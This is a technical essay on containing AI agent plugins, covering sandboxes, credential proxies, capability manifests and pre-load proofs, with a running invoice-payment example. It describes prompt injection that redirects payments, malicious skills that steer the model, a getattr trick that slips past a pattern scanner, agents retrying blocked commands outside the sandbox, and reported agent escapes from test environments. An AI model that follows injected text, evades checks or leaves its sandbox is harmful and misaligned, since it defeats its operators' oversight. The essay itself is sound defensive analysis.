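Programs ran with more authority than they needed long before AI agents existed. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, respond to the player and save the score in one file. On an ordinary operating system, it runs with all the user's rights, so it can also delete the user's files or search their email. Miller argues for the principle of least authority, which gives each program only the authority it needs.

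Object capabilities are one way to apply this principle. A program can act on an object, such as a file, only if it holds a reference to it. The reference both identifies the object and grants permission to use it, and no program can forge one. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when designers of shared computers proposed that the system keep a list of capabilities for each computation.

In Miller's model, a program called Bob can have a reference to an object called Carol for only four reasons:

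- Bob already had the reference when the system started.
- Bob created Carol.
- Another program had the reference and gave it to Bob when it created him.
- A program with references to both Bob and Carol sent Bob a copy.

A script that starts without a reference to the credentials file can get one only if another program that has the reference passes it on. An operator can follow the references to work out the most a script could ever reach, without having to understand its code.

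Two Unix commands for copying a file show the difference this makes:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives cp two file names. cp needs access to all of the user's files so that it can open whichever ones the user names. In the second command, the shell opens the two files and hands them to cat, which needs no other access. On a normal Unix system, both programs still run with all the user's rights, but only cat could do its job without them.

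Handing over open files would also have protected the compiler in the earlier confused-deputy example, because the user couldn't have opened the billing file to hand it over.

A reference normally works forever, so a plugin may keep its access for longer than its task requires. Miller describes a remedy called a caretaker, a small object that forwards requests to the real object until its owner switches it off. The company could give a plugin a caretaker for the invoice folder and switch the caretaker off when the day's payments are complete.

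### A capability list for the invoice plugin

The plugin's manifest declares three capabilities, but no single part of the plugin needs all of them:

| Capability | Target | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | The invoice folder | The model, to read an invoice |
| Fetch data | The exchange-rate host | The script |
| Pay | The runtime's pay tool | The model, to pay a supplier |

Under least authority, the script would receive only the connection to the exchange-rate host. An attacker who took over the script could then report false rates, but couldn't read an invoice or make a payment. If the runtime applied the whole list to every part of the plugin, the attacker could also read invoices and make payments.

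The script also needs a few things that the manifest leaves out, such as the Python interpreter and system libraries. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, has defaults for these. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, programs can read system folders such as /usr and /lib but not change them, and can write only to the working folder and /tmp. An operator has to list any other folder.

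### Ways to enforce the list

Few existing programs use object capabilities throughout, so operators usually put a boundary around an ordinary program:

| Boundary | Effects that pass through it | Parts that must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | File access, network connections and other requests to the system | The system's kernel and the sandbox's rules |
| gVisor | The same requests | gVisor and the parts of the real kernel it uses |
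| Small virtual machine | Everything that leaves the virtual machine | The software and hardware that separate it from the host |
| WebAssembly with WASI | Every call to a function outside the program | The WebAssembly engine and the functions it supplies |
| Network proxy | Outgoing connections | The proxy and the block on all other routes |
| Credential proxy | Requests that need a secret | The proxy and the service that receives the secret |

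A program opens files and connections by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. An operating-system sandbox has the kernel check these calls against a set of rules. The rules also apply to any program that the sandboxed program starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another script. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. OpenShell's uses Landlock, which controls access to files, and seccomp, which blocks dangerous types of system call.

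A plugin in an operating-system sandbox still makes system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the plugin and that one. The second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. This adds time to each system call, so a program that opens thousands of small files slows down much more than one that mostly calculates. For a script that makes one web request per invoice, the delay should be negligible.

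A small virtual machine gives the plugin its own kernel on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the layer below it. Each virtual machine needs its own memory and takes time to start. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated environments such as virtual machines for running code that an agent has written. OpenShell's virtual machines have no network device, only a private channel to the software that checks their requests.

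WebAssembly is a compact code format that runs both inside and outside web browsers. A WebAssembly program can calculate and use its own memory, but it can't make system calls. To reach anything else, it has to call functions that the surrounding software supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) standardises such functions for files, clocks and networking. To open a file, the program has to start from a folder that the surrounding software has opened for it, much as the shell opens files for cat.

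Of these boundaries, WASI comes closest to Miller's model. However, developers have to compile their programs for it, and it has no standard way to start other programs. It therefore suits a small script better than a coding agent that runs compilers and test suites.

### Checking connections and hiding credentials

A list of allowed hosts works only if programs can't bypass it. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs commands in a separate network environment with no outside connection. The only way out is a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested host name against the list. By default, the proxy also refuses most names that point to the user's own machine.

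By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a request for an exchange rate from an upload of invoices to the same host. OpenShell's proxy can decrypt traffic and apply rules to individual requests. An operator could allow the script to read from one address on the exchange-rate host and forbid everything else. At first, the proxy only logs violations of these rules, and the operator has to change a setting to make it block them.

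OpenShell also checks which program opened a connection. It records the program's hash the first time it encounters the program and refuses connections if the hash later changes. This check is less useful for the invoice plugin because the program that opens the connection is normally the Python interpreter, whose hash stays the same when someone changes the script.

Credentials need separate protection because a password or API key is just data. Miller notes that permissions in his model don't limit access to data, so a program that learns a private key can send it to someone else, who can use it from another machine.

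Both Claude Code and OpenShell can keep the real key outside the sandbox. The program inside receives a placeholder, and when it sends a request to an approved host, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. If the program sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't log in with it. Claude Code protects only the credentials that the user lists, and the proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the replacement. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to a listed file instead of replacing the key in it.

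A proxy can also check how a program uses the credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a proxy in the web version of Claude Code, where the agent works on code in the cloud. The agent has only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is uploading changes to the right branch before adding the real token and contacting GitHub.

A hijacked plugin can't steal the key, but without such a check it can still use the key through the proxy. Similarly, the bank password should stay with the runtime's pay tool, but the invoice plugin can still request any payment the tool accepts.

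### The sandboxes in current coding agents

The main coding agents differ widely in what they contain by default:

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On | On |
| What runs inside | Shell commands and programs they start | Commands and programs they start | The whole agent, including plugins and local MCP servers |
| File access | Can read almost everything and write to the working folder | Usually only the current workspace | Only listed folders |
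| Network access | Hosts that the user or a rule has approved | Off | Only listed hosts |

The row on what runs inside matters most for plugins. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers or hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. These have the user's full access even when the sandbox is on. If the invoice plugin's author offered it as a local MCP server instead of a skill, the same script would run without containment. To contain these programs too, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, virtual machine or similar boundary.

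Codex has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Windows had no suitable built-in sandbox, so OpenAI built one. InfoQ (2026) reports that this sandbox runs commands under separate Windows accounts with reduced rights and can control their network access with firewall rules. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside a Linux environment.

Sandboxes can also reduce approval prompts, because a command with limited reach needs less supervision. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. This should help with approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

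Anthropic built Claude Code's sandbox from operating system features, so users don't have to start and manage a container. For many users, the more noticeable effect is probably that some programs stop working. The container tool Docker fails inside the sandbox, and most database clients can't connect even to an approved host because they don't use its proxy. Users can exempt such a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with full access.

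Claude Code can also leave the sandbox by itself. When a command fails there, the model may try to run it again outside. The user usually sees a prompt first, but if an earlier rule allows the command, it runs outside without one. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. An operator can switch off both behaviours, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

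NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* argues that a control is ineffective if the agent can choose not to use it. OpenShell therefore creates the boundary first and starts the agent inside it. NVIDIA has a product to promote, but the argument is sound for plugins because a malicious skill can instruct the model to ask for a less restricted option.

### The guarantee

Containment guarantees that, while the boundary holds, neither the model nor the script can cause effects outside the allowed list. The operating system or a proxy checks each attempt.

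The guarantee holds only if every part of the plugin runs inside the boundary, the parts in the table above work correctly, and the plugin cannot change its own list. OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, though an operator can change the network rules later. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from editing its settings, skills folder and list of MCP servers.

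Containment at run time lets a plugin attempt actions beyond its limits but blocks their effects. Metere's formal definition is stricter and counts even a refused request for an undeclared capability as a violation.

### Permissions that reach too far

Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which also includes whatever a program can cause through others. Suppose Bob can't write to the password file but can send messages to Alice, who can write to it. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the file without permission to write to it.

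A sandboxed plugin gains authority if it can write a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs. Claude Code therefore blocks changes to several such files in the working folder, including the shell's startup files. An operator can still create this risk by making other folders writable. Anthropic also warns that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine.

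Permission lists also tend to grow. Miller points out that the authority a program needs changes while it runs, so a fixed list has to cover everything it might need at any time. In Claude Code, a user who approves a host with "don't ask again" allows it in all future sessions. In OpenShell, an approved host stays on the list until someone recreates the sandbox, so recreating it regularly removes old exceptions. NVIDIA also offers a policy prover, which checks whether a policy stays within the operator's limits and, if it doesn't, finds a specific action that exceeds them.

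### Data sent through an allowed host

NVIDIA warns that a plugin can use any allowed host to send data out. The risk depends on who can read what arrives there. If the invoice script sent invoice data to an honest exchange-rate service, the data would probably end up in that company's logs, where an attacker would struggle to get it. A site like GitHub is much riskier, because the attacker can open an account there and collect the data. Anthropic advises considering this risk before allowing such broad domains.

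Rules about individual requests reduce the risk, but even a request to read a web page can carry data in its address. It's safer to keep the data away from any part of the plugin that can connect to outside hosts. If the script can reach the exchange-rate host but not the invoice folder, it has very little to send.

### Plugins that share a boundary

Suppose the company also installs a plugin that sends emails, and both plugins run in the same sandbox. The sandbox has to allow everything that either of them needs. If I is the invoice plugin's list and E is the email plugin's, each plugin can now use

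I ∪ E

Both plugins can now email the company's invoices to a stranger, which neither could do alone. OpenAI advises running workloads that must not share data in separate environments, and this also makes sense for plugins from different authors.

Plugins that run in the same process are even harder to separate because they may be able to read and change each other's memory. Miller excludes C++ from the object-capability model because a program can turn a number into a reference. He also excludes ordinary Java, where objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other. Some agents load plugins into their own process. Claude Code's "mods", for example, run inside Claude Code, and the sandbox doesn't apply to them.

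Running skills in separate processes doesn't fully isolate them, because a hostile skill can include instructions for the model to use another plugin's tools. The sandbox can't detect this because the model is using each tool as the allowlist permits. To prevent it, the operator needs either policy rules for individual calls or labels that track where the instructions came from.

The boundary can also have flaws. NVIDIA mentions reports from summer 2026 that advanced agents found unexpected ways out of their test environments.

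### Containment and the three failures

Containment stops failure A. The operating system blocks the updated script from opening the credentials file because the file isn't on the list. If the script obtained the credentials in some other way, the proxy would still block its connection to the attacker's host. A log of blocked requests would give the company a reason to inspect the update.

With Claude Code's default file rules, a sandboxed script can read most files on the computer, including credentials, so only the network check would prevent it from stealing them. In an interactive session, this check may ask the user whether to allow the new host, and a tired user might agree. The company should therefore also block access to credential files.

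The attacker could also add the credentials file and the new host to the plugin's manifest. If the runtime accepted the new manifest automatically, it would permit the theft. The runtime should keep enforcing the manifest the company approved until a person approves any additions.

Containment doesn't stop failures B and C, because the payment tool is on the list. The sandbox allows payments to the attacker as well as to Keller Paper, and payments of 125,000 euros as well as 1,250. In failure B, containment still prevents some further damage. For example, if the agent has no way to send emails, the injected text can't get it to email the supplier list to the attacker.

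A narrower capability would stop both failures. Once someone has approved a purchase order for 1,250 euros, the runtime could replace the agent's general payment tool with a single-use reference that can pay only Keller Paper and only up to that amount. The runtime would need the correct supplier and amount before the model reads the invoice, and a policy rule would need the same information.

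## Proving before loading that a plugin stays within its declared capabilities

A sandbox blocks the updated invoice script only when the script tries to open the credentials file. An analysis of the code could find the same problem before the runtime loads the plugin. If the analysis is sound, a clean result, unlike a clean test run, covers every input and every path through the script, including a theft scheduled for next month.

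The approach comes from operating systems. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the kernel publish a safety policy and accept outside programs that came with a formal proof that they obeyed it. They called this proof-carrying code. The kernel doesn't need to trust a program's author, because a false proof fails the kernel's check. Necula writes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that this check is quick and needs no cryptography or outside authority.

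In May 2026 Metere proposed a similar scheme for skills, as a way to reach "formal", the highest of the verification levels described earlier.

### The property to prove

Let D be the set of capabilities in the manifest, and caps(τ) the set of capabilities that appear in τ, the trace of one session. Metere calls a plugin contained if, for every session that the runtime allows,

caps(τ) ⊆ D

For the invoice plugin, D contains the three capabilities listed earlier.

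A capability can enter the trace through a script or through the model. A script is a fixed program that an analyser can examine. The model's behaviour is much harder to predict, so Metere assumes that the model may request any call at any time.

### Every effect a script could have

For scripts, Metere uses abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s that runs a program on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. Suppose the invoice script fetches exchange rates for 30 days:

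```python
for day in range(30):
    requests.get("https://rates.example/" + str(day))
```

The analyser summarises the 30 addresses as "any page on rates.example" instead of working through each one, and repeats the loop only until the summary stops changing. If a summary would keep growing, a step called widening replaces it with a broader one, such as "any whole number from 0 upwards", so that the analysis always ends.

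The analyser also has a rule for each operation that can affect the outside world:

| Operation in the script | Effect the analyser records |
|---|---|
| requests.get(u) | A connection to any host that u could name |
| open(p, "w") | An irreversible write to any path that p could name |
| exec(text), which runs text as code | Every possible effect |
| Starting another program | Every possible effect, unless the analyser has also examined that program |

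If every recorded effect belongs to D, the script passes. By Metere's theorem, a passing script can't have an effect outside D, whatever its input.

In failure A, the update adds a read of the credentials file and a connection to the attacker's host. Neither effect is in D, so the script fails.

The analysis that provides this certainty also raises false alarms. If a script takes a file name from a settings file, the analyser may have to treat the script as able to open any file. A script that uses exec fails even when the text it runs is harmless. Metere expects such constructs to be rare in well-maintained skills and would leave the skills that need them at a lower level.

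### Checking the model's calls

The model's calls all go through one function in the runtime, the dispatcher. Metere gives it a refinement type, which is an ordinary type with a condition attached:

dispatch : { call | capability(call) ∈ D } → result

A compiler that supports such types rejects code that passes a call to the dispatcher without first establishing the condition. If the dispatcher is also the only route to the file system, the network and the payment tool, no call outside D can reach them.

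Metere describes this as stronger than a check at run time, because the compiler rules out bad calls before the program starts. But a model's call arrives as text after the compiler has finished, so the runtime can establish the condition only by testing the call when it comes in. The compiler proves only that no programmer forgot the test, which is useful in a large runtime.

A compiler can do more if the model's output is a program. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs.

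In the TACIT system, a function's type records which capabilities the function can use. A function of type `String ->{f} String` turns one text into another and may use the file f to do so. A function of type `String -> String` can't use any capability. TACIT gives the agent sensitive text in a sealed container that accepts only functions that can't use any capability. The agent can shorten or reformat the text without seeing it, but a program that also writes the text to a file doesn't compile.

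TACIT's trusted base includes the Scala compiler, TACIT's own library and the software that runs the checked programs. The agent's model may be fully under an attacker's control. In their experiments, Odersky and colleagues found no significant loss in how well agents did their tasks.

Almost no plugins are written in Scala, and TACIT does not protect a skill's Python or shell script unless someone rewrites it in Scala. Scala's capability tracking is also still experimental.

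### Looking for effects that the log misses

Metere's remaining method concerns the runtime's log of approved and completed actions. A solver searches for a session of at most K calls in which something in the world changes without a matching approved call in the log. It either produces such a session as an example or proves that none exists up to that length.

K is typically about 100, the number of calls the runtime buffers before it compares the log with the actual changes. For longer sessions, Metere relies on this audit check, which is described under runtime authorisation.

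A final theorem combines these results to prove containment for every session, but containment already follows from the script analysis and the dispatcher alone. The search and the audit check establish that the log is complete. This is useful to someone investigating an incident, but the audit check finds an unlogged payment only after the money has gone.

The solver also checks a description of the runtime, not the runtime's code. If the description includes the rule that every approved call gets a log entry, the solver will find that approved calls have log entries, even if the real logging code has a bug.

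Metere tested the audit check together with a filter for sensitive data on 9,724 messages from ten families of models. About half were meant to be attacks, and the software stopped 76.3% of those and raised no false alarms. Metere says the misses were failed attacks, such as refusals and malformed calls, and reports that the software stopped every message with a real fault. But Metere defines a real fault as one of the kinds the audit check was built to detect, which nearly guarantees that result.

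### The evidence bundle

A skill verified this way comes with four files: the list of effects for each script, the evidence from the type check, the result of the search, and a signed statement that ties the other three to the manifest. When the runtime loads the skill, it verifies the signature and repeats the checks on the files it received. If someone changed a script after signing, its list of effects, or at least its hash, will be different.

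Metere's runtime repeats the script analysis, whereas the host in Necula's scheme only checks a finished proof. The runtime would therefore reach the same verdict on the script without the bundle, and the analyser belongs to the trusted base, along with the type checker and the solver. Metere acknowledges that these tools have bugs and records their versions so that an operator can audit or replace them. Some type checkers and solvers can also produce certificates that a separate program verifies, which is closer to Necula's scheme.

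Metere describes two different responses to a failed check. In one place, the runtime refuses to load a skill whose list of effects has changed. In another, a skill that fails any step drops to the level "declared", where the runtime still approves every irreversible call on the manifest's list without asking anyone. The invoice plugin could therefore fail its proof and go on making payments. It would be safer to refuse to load the skill, or to drop it to "unverified", where a person decides each payment.

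Metere illustrates the process with a skill that summarises web pages. Its manifest declares that the skill can connect to one domain and read from a cache folder. The script downloads a page, saves it in the cache and reads it back, so the analyser reports a third effect, writing to the cache. The skill's author can add this capability to the manifest or rewrite the script. After the author corrects the manifest, the solver searches sessions of up to 100 calls in a few seconds and finds no violation.

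The most practical benefit of such an analysis is that it reveals behaviour the manifest omits. The undeclared write in the example is harmless, but a reviewer who read only the manifest would have had a wrong idea of what the skill does. The example also contains a small mistake. Metere's analyser reports the write as reversible, but in Metere's vocabulary a write is reversible only if it goes through the runtime's buffer, and a Python script that saves a file directly bypasses the buffer.

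### Refused calls and the two-bit limit

Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the supplier list, and the model requests an email tool. The dispatcher refuses the call because D doesn't include the email capability, so no email is sent. But Metere's definition of a trace includes refused calls, so the capability appears in caps(τ) but not in D, and the plugin has violated containment.

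No dispatcher can prevent this, because it acts only after the model has written the call. The proof of the final theorem goes from "no undeclared call reaches the system" to "no undeclared capability appears in the trace", which doesn't follow. The theorem holds if the trace includes only effects that the runtime carried out. This correction doesn't weaken the operator's protection, since a refused email does no harm, but the error is noticeable in a proof meant to be precise.

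Another claim is more misleading. Metere argues that a model under an attacker's control can leak at most

log₂(|D| + 1) bits

per call, where |D| is the number of declared capabilities. A call either uses one of these capabilities or gets refused, which makes |D| + 1 possible outcomes. For the invoice plugin, this is log₂(4), or 2 bits.

The formula counts only which capability the call uses and ignores its arguments. If the plugin may send a request to the exchange-rate host, a request body of 1,000 bytes can carry 8,000 bits. Even a payment can carry more than 17 bits through its amount alone, because there are 200,000 possible amounts from 0.01 to 2,000.00 euros. Metere mentions that summaries of paths and hosts could tighten the limit, but without them 2 bits is not an upper bound on leakage.

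### What the released code checks

Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, describes the software that contains these methods, a hardened version of OpenClaw for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. By default, the released code replaces each method with something simpler:

| Part | Design | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | Abstract interpretation | Text patterns for Python, shell, JavaScript and TypeScript |
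| Dispatcher | Types that a compiler checks | A check at run time that raises an error |
| Search for unlogged effects | Solver | Trying every possible sequence of calls |

The run-time check is a reasonable substitute because the dispatcher needs one anyway. The text patterns are a much bigger loss. A sound analyser has to treat anything it can't interpret as having every possible effect. A pattern scanner does the opposite, and text that matches no pattern counts as harmless. Metere's scanner makes an exception for a list of risky constructs such as exec, which it treats as the worst case. An attacker has to find only one construct that isn't on the list. For example, this program deletes a file without containing the text `os.remove`:

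```python
import os
delete = getattr(os, "re" + "move")
delete("ledger.csv")
```

A pattern for getattr would catch this version, but Python offers many other ways to reach the same function. The theorem about scripts therefore doesn't apply to the released scanner. Metere notes that operators can plug in established tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL. These would catch more, but they are bug-finding tools, and neither is guaranteed to find every effect.

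With ten declared capabilities, the search can try every sequence in practice only up to about eight calls. Each call has 11 possible outcomes, so eight calls give about 214 million (11⁸) possible sequences and 100 calls give about 10¹⁰⁴. The 100-call result in Metere's example came from a solver, so an operator with the default software couldn't reproduce it.

If the rule for logging a call doesn't depend on earlier calls, proving that a single call from any starting state gets logged also proves that every call gets logged in a session of any length. A long search may therefore be unnecessary for this property.

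The search also seems to depend very little on the plugin. The hash that identifies a search covers only D and the maximum length, so two plugins with the same manifest would share one search, even if their scripts do different things.

Metere reports that all 53 unit tests for these components pass. They check, for example, that the scanner finds the patterns it should, that the dispatcher rejects undeclared calls and that the runtime detects a changed evidence file. Metere's test suite for the whole framework has 356 cases, including 95 simulated attacks. Unit tests can find programming errors, but they don't measure how many effects the scanner misses in real skills.

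Later work has brought proofs closer to the software that runs. *Agenra* (2026) is a policy language for agents, with proofs written in Lean, like Cedar's. Some of the proofs cover the checking functions in the deployed software, and others cover separate models. An automatic audit rejects unfinished proofs and extra assumptions. But the proofs rely on correct tool descriptions and don't cover hidden effects, so they couldn't rule out a theft inside a script.

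### SkillFortify's capability levels

Bhardwaj's tool SkillFortify, from earlier in 2026, also compares what a skill can do with what it declares, but describes capabilities more coarsely. It assigns each skill a level of access to eight kinds of resource: files, the network, environment variables (settings that a program inherits, which often include passwords), the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. The levels are

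none ⊑ read ⊑ write ⊑ admin

where ⊑ means "no higher than". The tool infers a level from what it finds in the skill. A web address means at least "read" for the network, a request that sends data means "write", and a shell command means "write" for the shell. The skill passes if, for every resource r,

inferred(r) ⊑ declared(r)

Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes the tool's check can't exceed its declared level for any resource. More findings can only raise a level, so the tool needs to scan each skill only once. It scanned 540 skills in about 0.3 seconds.

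The levels don't specify which files or hosts a plugin may access, which matters in failure A. The invoice plugin already has "read" access to files, including the credentials file as well as the invoice folder. If the updated script sends the credentials in the body of a request, the network level rises from "read" to "write" and the comparison fails. If it puts them in the address of an ordinary page request, the level stays at "read" and the comparison misses the theft. Metere's capabilities specify the folder and the host, so a sound analysis based on them would catch both versions.

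The comparison also requires a declaration. Pandey and colleagues point out that the one permission-like field in the skill format restricts nothing, so a skill can reach far more than it lists. Android apps, by contrast, tended to request too many permissions, because the system blocked them from using any they hadn't requested. Skill developers have little reason to write accurate declarations until runtimes enforce them.

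SkillFortify extends the idea to a skill's dependencies. It gives a solver one true-or-false variable for each version of each skill and bans every version whose capabilities exceed the company's policy. The solver then finds a compatible set of versions or proves that none exists. For 1,000 skills, this took a median of 27 milliseconds.

Its trust score is less convincing. The score is a weighted average of four values between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.3 for the skill's origin, 0.3 for the analysis of its behaviour, 0.2 for its popularity and 0.2 for its history. A skill with a score of at least 0.75 gets the label "formally verified". But a skill with 0.2 for behaviour and 1 for everything else would score 0.76. An operator who requires this label could therefore admit a popular skill with poor analysis results.

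### How a sound analysis missed 20 malicious skills

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, all generated for the purpose. The headline result is an F1 score of 96.15% with 100% precision. Precision P is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall R is the share of malicious skills that the tool flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With P = 1, this gives R = 0.9615 / (2 − 0.9615), or about 92.6%. The tool should therefore have caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and missed 20, and the detailed results confirm it:

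| Attack | Missed |
|---|---|
| Dependency confusion (a public package with the name of a company's private one) | 8 of 8 |
| Typosquatting (a name that resembles a popular skill's) | 4 of 8 |
| Prompt injection | 3 of 24 |
| Data theft over HTTP | 2 of 30 |
| Data theft over DNS, the system that looks up web addresses | 1 of 18 |
| Credential theft | 1 of 30 |
| Encoded or disguised code | 1 of 26 |
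| Six other types | 0 of 126 |

These misses don't contradict the theorem, which is about whether a skill exceeds its declared levels, not whether it is malicious. Twelve of the 20 use a name that imitates another skill's, which the analyser can't recognise without a list of the genuine names. A prompt injection is text meant to persuade the model, and none of the eight resources covers that.

The other five are harder to excuse, because data theft uses the network and credential theft often uses environment variables, both of which the levels cover. They can still be missed because the soundness theorem covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts from a skill. Bhardwaj writes that a command assembled from fragments at run time is "outside the theorem, not a counterexample to it". Short configurations for MCP servers also gave the tool little text to analyze, and they account for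 14 of the 20 misses.

This is a consistent position, but it considerably weakens the guarantee against a malicious author, who can break the assumption by assembling a command from fragments. The guarantee is more useful with honest authors, who rarely disguise their commands and may simply have forgotten to update the manifest.

SkillFortify raised no false alarms on the 270 harmless skills, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 1.4% for its false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj rightly says that the lack of false alarms doesn't follow from soundness, since a sound analysis usually produces more of them. The harmless skills were designed to contain nothing suspicious. Real harmless skills often run shell commands and connect to the internet, so they would be a harder test.

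SkillFortify has a rule that looks for encoded data together with a connection to an outside host, a simple form of information-flow analysis. Bhardwaj expected it to find thefts that the text patterns miss. The rule fired 44 times on the malicious skills, but only on skills that the patterns had already flagged. Bhardwaj reports that it therefore added no detections, but still claims in the introduction that it did.

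Every generated skill with this combination also contained a text pattern that the tool recognised, so the information-flow rule couldn't catch anything extra. The result therefore doesn't show that information-flow analysis is useless for skills. Bhardwaj suggests a test with thefts spread over several steps that each look harmless, but didn't build one.

### What a proof adds, and what it can't see

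A proof about the script covers what build attestations and a policy engine leave out, including effects that never appear in a tool call. It works especially well with provenance, because the proof applies to one exact version of the script and the company needs a hash to know that it is running that version.

Unlike a sandbox, a proof can reject a plugin before it runs and gives the reviewer a list of everything the script might do. But a sandbox also works on scripts that no analyser can handle, however cleverly the author has disguised the code. A company that can have only one of them should choose the sandbox.

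Neither the script analysis nor SkillFortify's theorem covers what a skill's instructions make the model do. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of 68,312 skills, found 6,590 with actions that need more privilege than they should have. In 5,541 of these (84%), such actions came from the written instructions. Metere's dispatcher would refuse the resulting calls if they were outside D, but the instructions can direct the model to use any declared capability in any way. The model can also reveal secrets in an ordinary message to someone who shouldn't read them, which involves no capability. Metere acknowledges this and leaves it to other filters.

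A proof for each plugin doesn't cover what plugins can do together, either. Metere lists leaks between skills among the attacks the method eliminates, because each skill's calls have to match its own manifest. That requirement keeps one skill from using another's permissions, but data can still move between them. In the earlier example of the invoice and email plugins, the model could send invoices to a stranger while every call stayed within its own plugin's manifest.

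*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) addresses this gap with KnotScryer, a tool that checks the combination of skills the company installs. It summarises what each skill can receive, produce and affect, then searches for paths on which one skill's output reaches a dangerous action in another. The summaries rely partly on rules of thumb for reading a skill's text, so a clean result is evidence, but not proof, that no such path exists.

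*SCAFFOLD* (2026) proposes a more careful way to record what any such check has established. The record lists the exact version of the skill, the setting in which it will run, the claim, the evidence, the assumptions and anything known that could defeat the claim. The setting includes the model, tools, privileges and policy version. A proof for the invoice plugin would then come with conditions, such as that the company hasn't since installed a plugin that sends emails.

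### What happens to the three failures

In failure A, a sound analyser would reject the update, and the released scanners would probably catch a careless version. But the attacker can download the same scanners and rewrite the script until it passes. A proof also doesn't help if the attacker declares the new file and host in the manifest, so a person still has to approve any additions to it.

In failure B, the proof holds throughout the attack because paying is a declared capability. If an operator added a list of approved payees to that capability, the dispatcher would enforce the same list as a policy engine.

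In failure C, a manifest limit on the payment amount would work like the limit in a payment policy. Analyzing the plugin before loading makes no difference, because the model chooses the amount when it reads the invoice.

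## How the layers combine, and where they fail together

None of the layers stops all three failures by itself under every condition. For the invoice plugin, they compare as follows:

| Layer | A: an update steals credentials | B: an invoice redirects a payment | C: the model misreads the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Not addressed | Stopped if the schema lists the approved payees | Stopped if the wrong amount exceeds the schema's maximum |
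| Build provenance | Stopped if the update comes from outside the expected build, or if the agent verifies a pinned commit | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Runtime authorisation | Not addressed | Stopped if the policy allows only approved payees | Stopped if the wrong amount exceeds a limit or the purchase order |
| Tracking where data came from | Not addressed | Stopped if the runtime knows who sent each invoice and loses no labels | Not addressed |
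| Probabilistic verification | Not addressed | Stopped if a detector recognises the injected text | Stopped if repeated readings differ and a person checks |
| Capability containment | Stopped if the whole plugin runs inside the boundary and nobody approves a wider manifest | Stopped if the payment tool accepts only the payee on a purchase order | Stopped if the payment tool accepts only the amount on the order |
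| Proof before loading | Stopped if the analysis is sound and nobody approves a wider manifest | Stopped if the declared capability lists the payees | Stopped if the wrong amount exceeds a declared maximum |

For failure B, the runtime must also look up the supplier's account number itself.

The layers that stop failure A examine the plugin or limit what it can reach. Failures B and C look like ordinary use of the plugin, so most layers can stop them only with facts from the company, such as its supplier list. Column B looks stronger than it is, because schema validation, runtime authorisation, origin tracking and the proof's payee list would all rely on that same list, and an attacker who gets onto it defeats all four.

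### One payment through all the checks

Suppose the company uses every layer and Keller Paper sends its invoice for 1,250.00 euros. Each check leaves a gap before the next one:

1. **Installation.** The installer verifies the plugin's provenance and hash. Afterwards, the files are in an ordinary folder where another program can edit them.
2. **Loading.** The runtime hashes the folder again, and an analyser compares the script with the manifest. Someone could still replace the script between the analysis and its first run, unless the runtime executes a read-only copy of the files it analysed.
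3. **Reading.** The runtime labels the invoice with its sender before the model reads it. The label can disappear when other software converts the invoice to plain text.
4. **Validation.** The validator checks the form of the model's call, but the pay tool may interpret the same text differently. If a JSON object contains "amount" twice, some programs use the first value and others the last. The runtime should therefore parse the call once and pass on the parsed values.
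5. **Authorisation.** The policy engine checks the payee, the amount and the day's total. Another payment can change the total before this one goes out.
6. **Approval.** If the policy requires it, a person approves 1,250.00 euros for Keller Paper. Any software that reformats or repairs the arguments after that can change what the person approved.
7. **Execution.** The pay tool looks up the account number and sends the money. Someone may have changed that number since the approval.

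The company can therefore pay the wrong account even if every check is correct about what it examined. The runtime can close the gaps from validation onwards by freezing the call before the first check, using that same copy throughout, and cancelling the call if any fact it depended on has changed.

### PACE and the action finally taken

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a gate that works this way in *PACE*. The gate stores a fixed copy of each argument, or a reference to a specific version of a file. It then makes two checks, and just before the call runs, it cancels the call if the session or policy has changed in the meantime.

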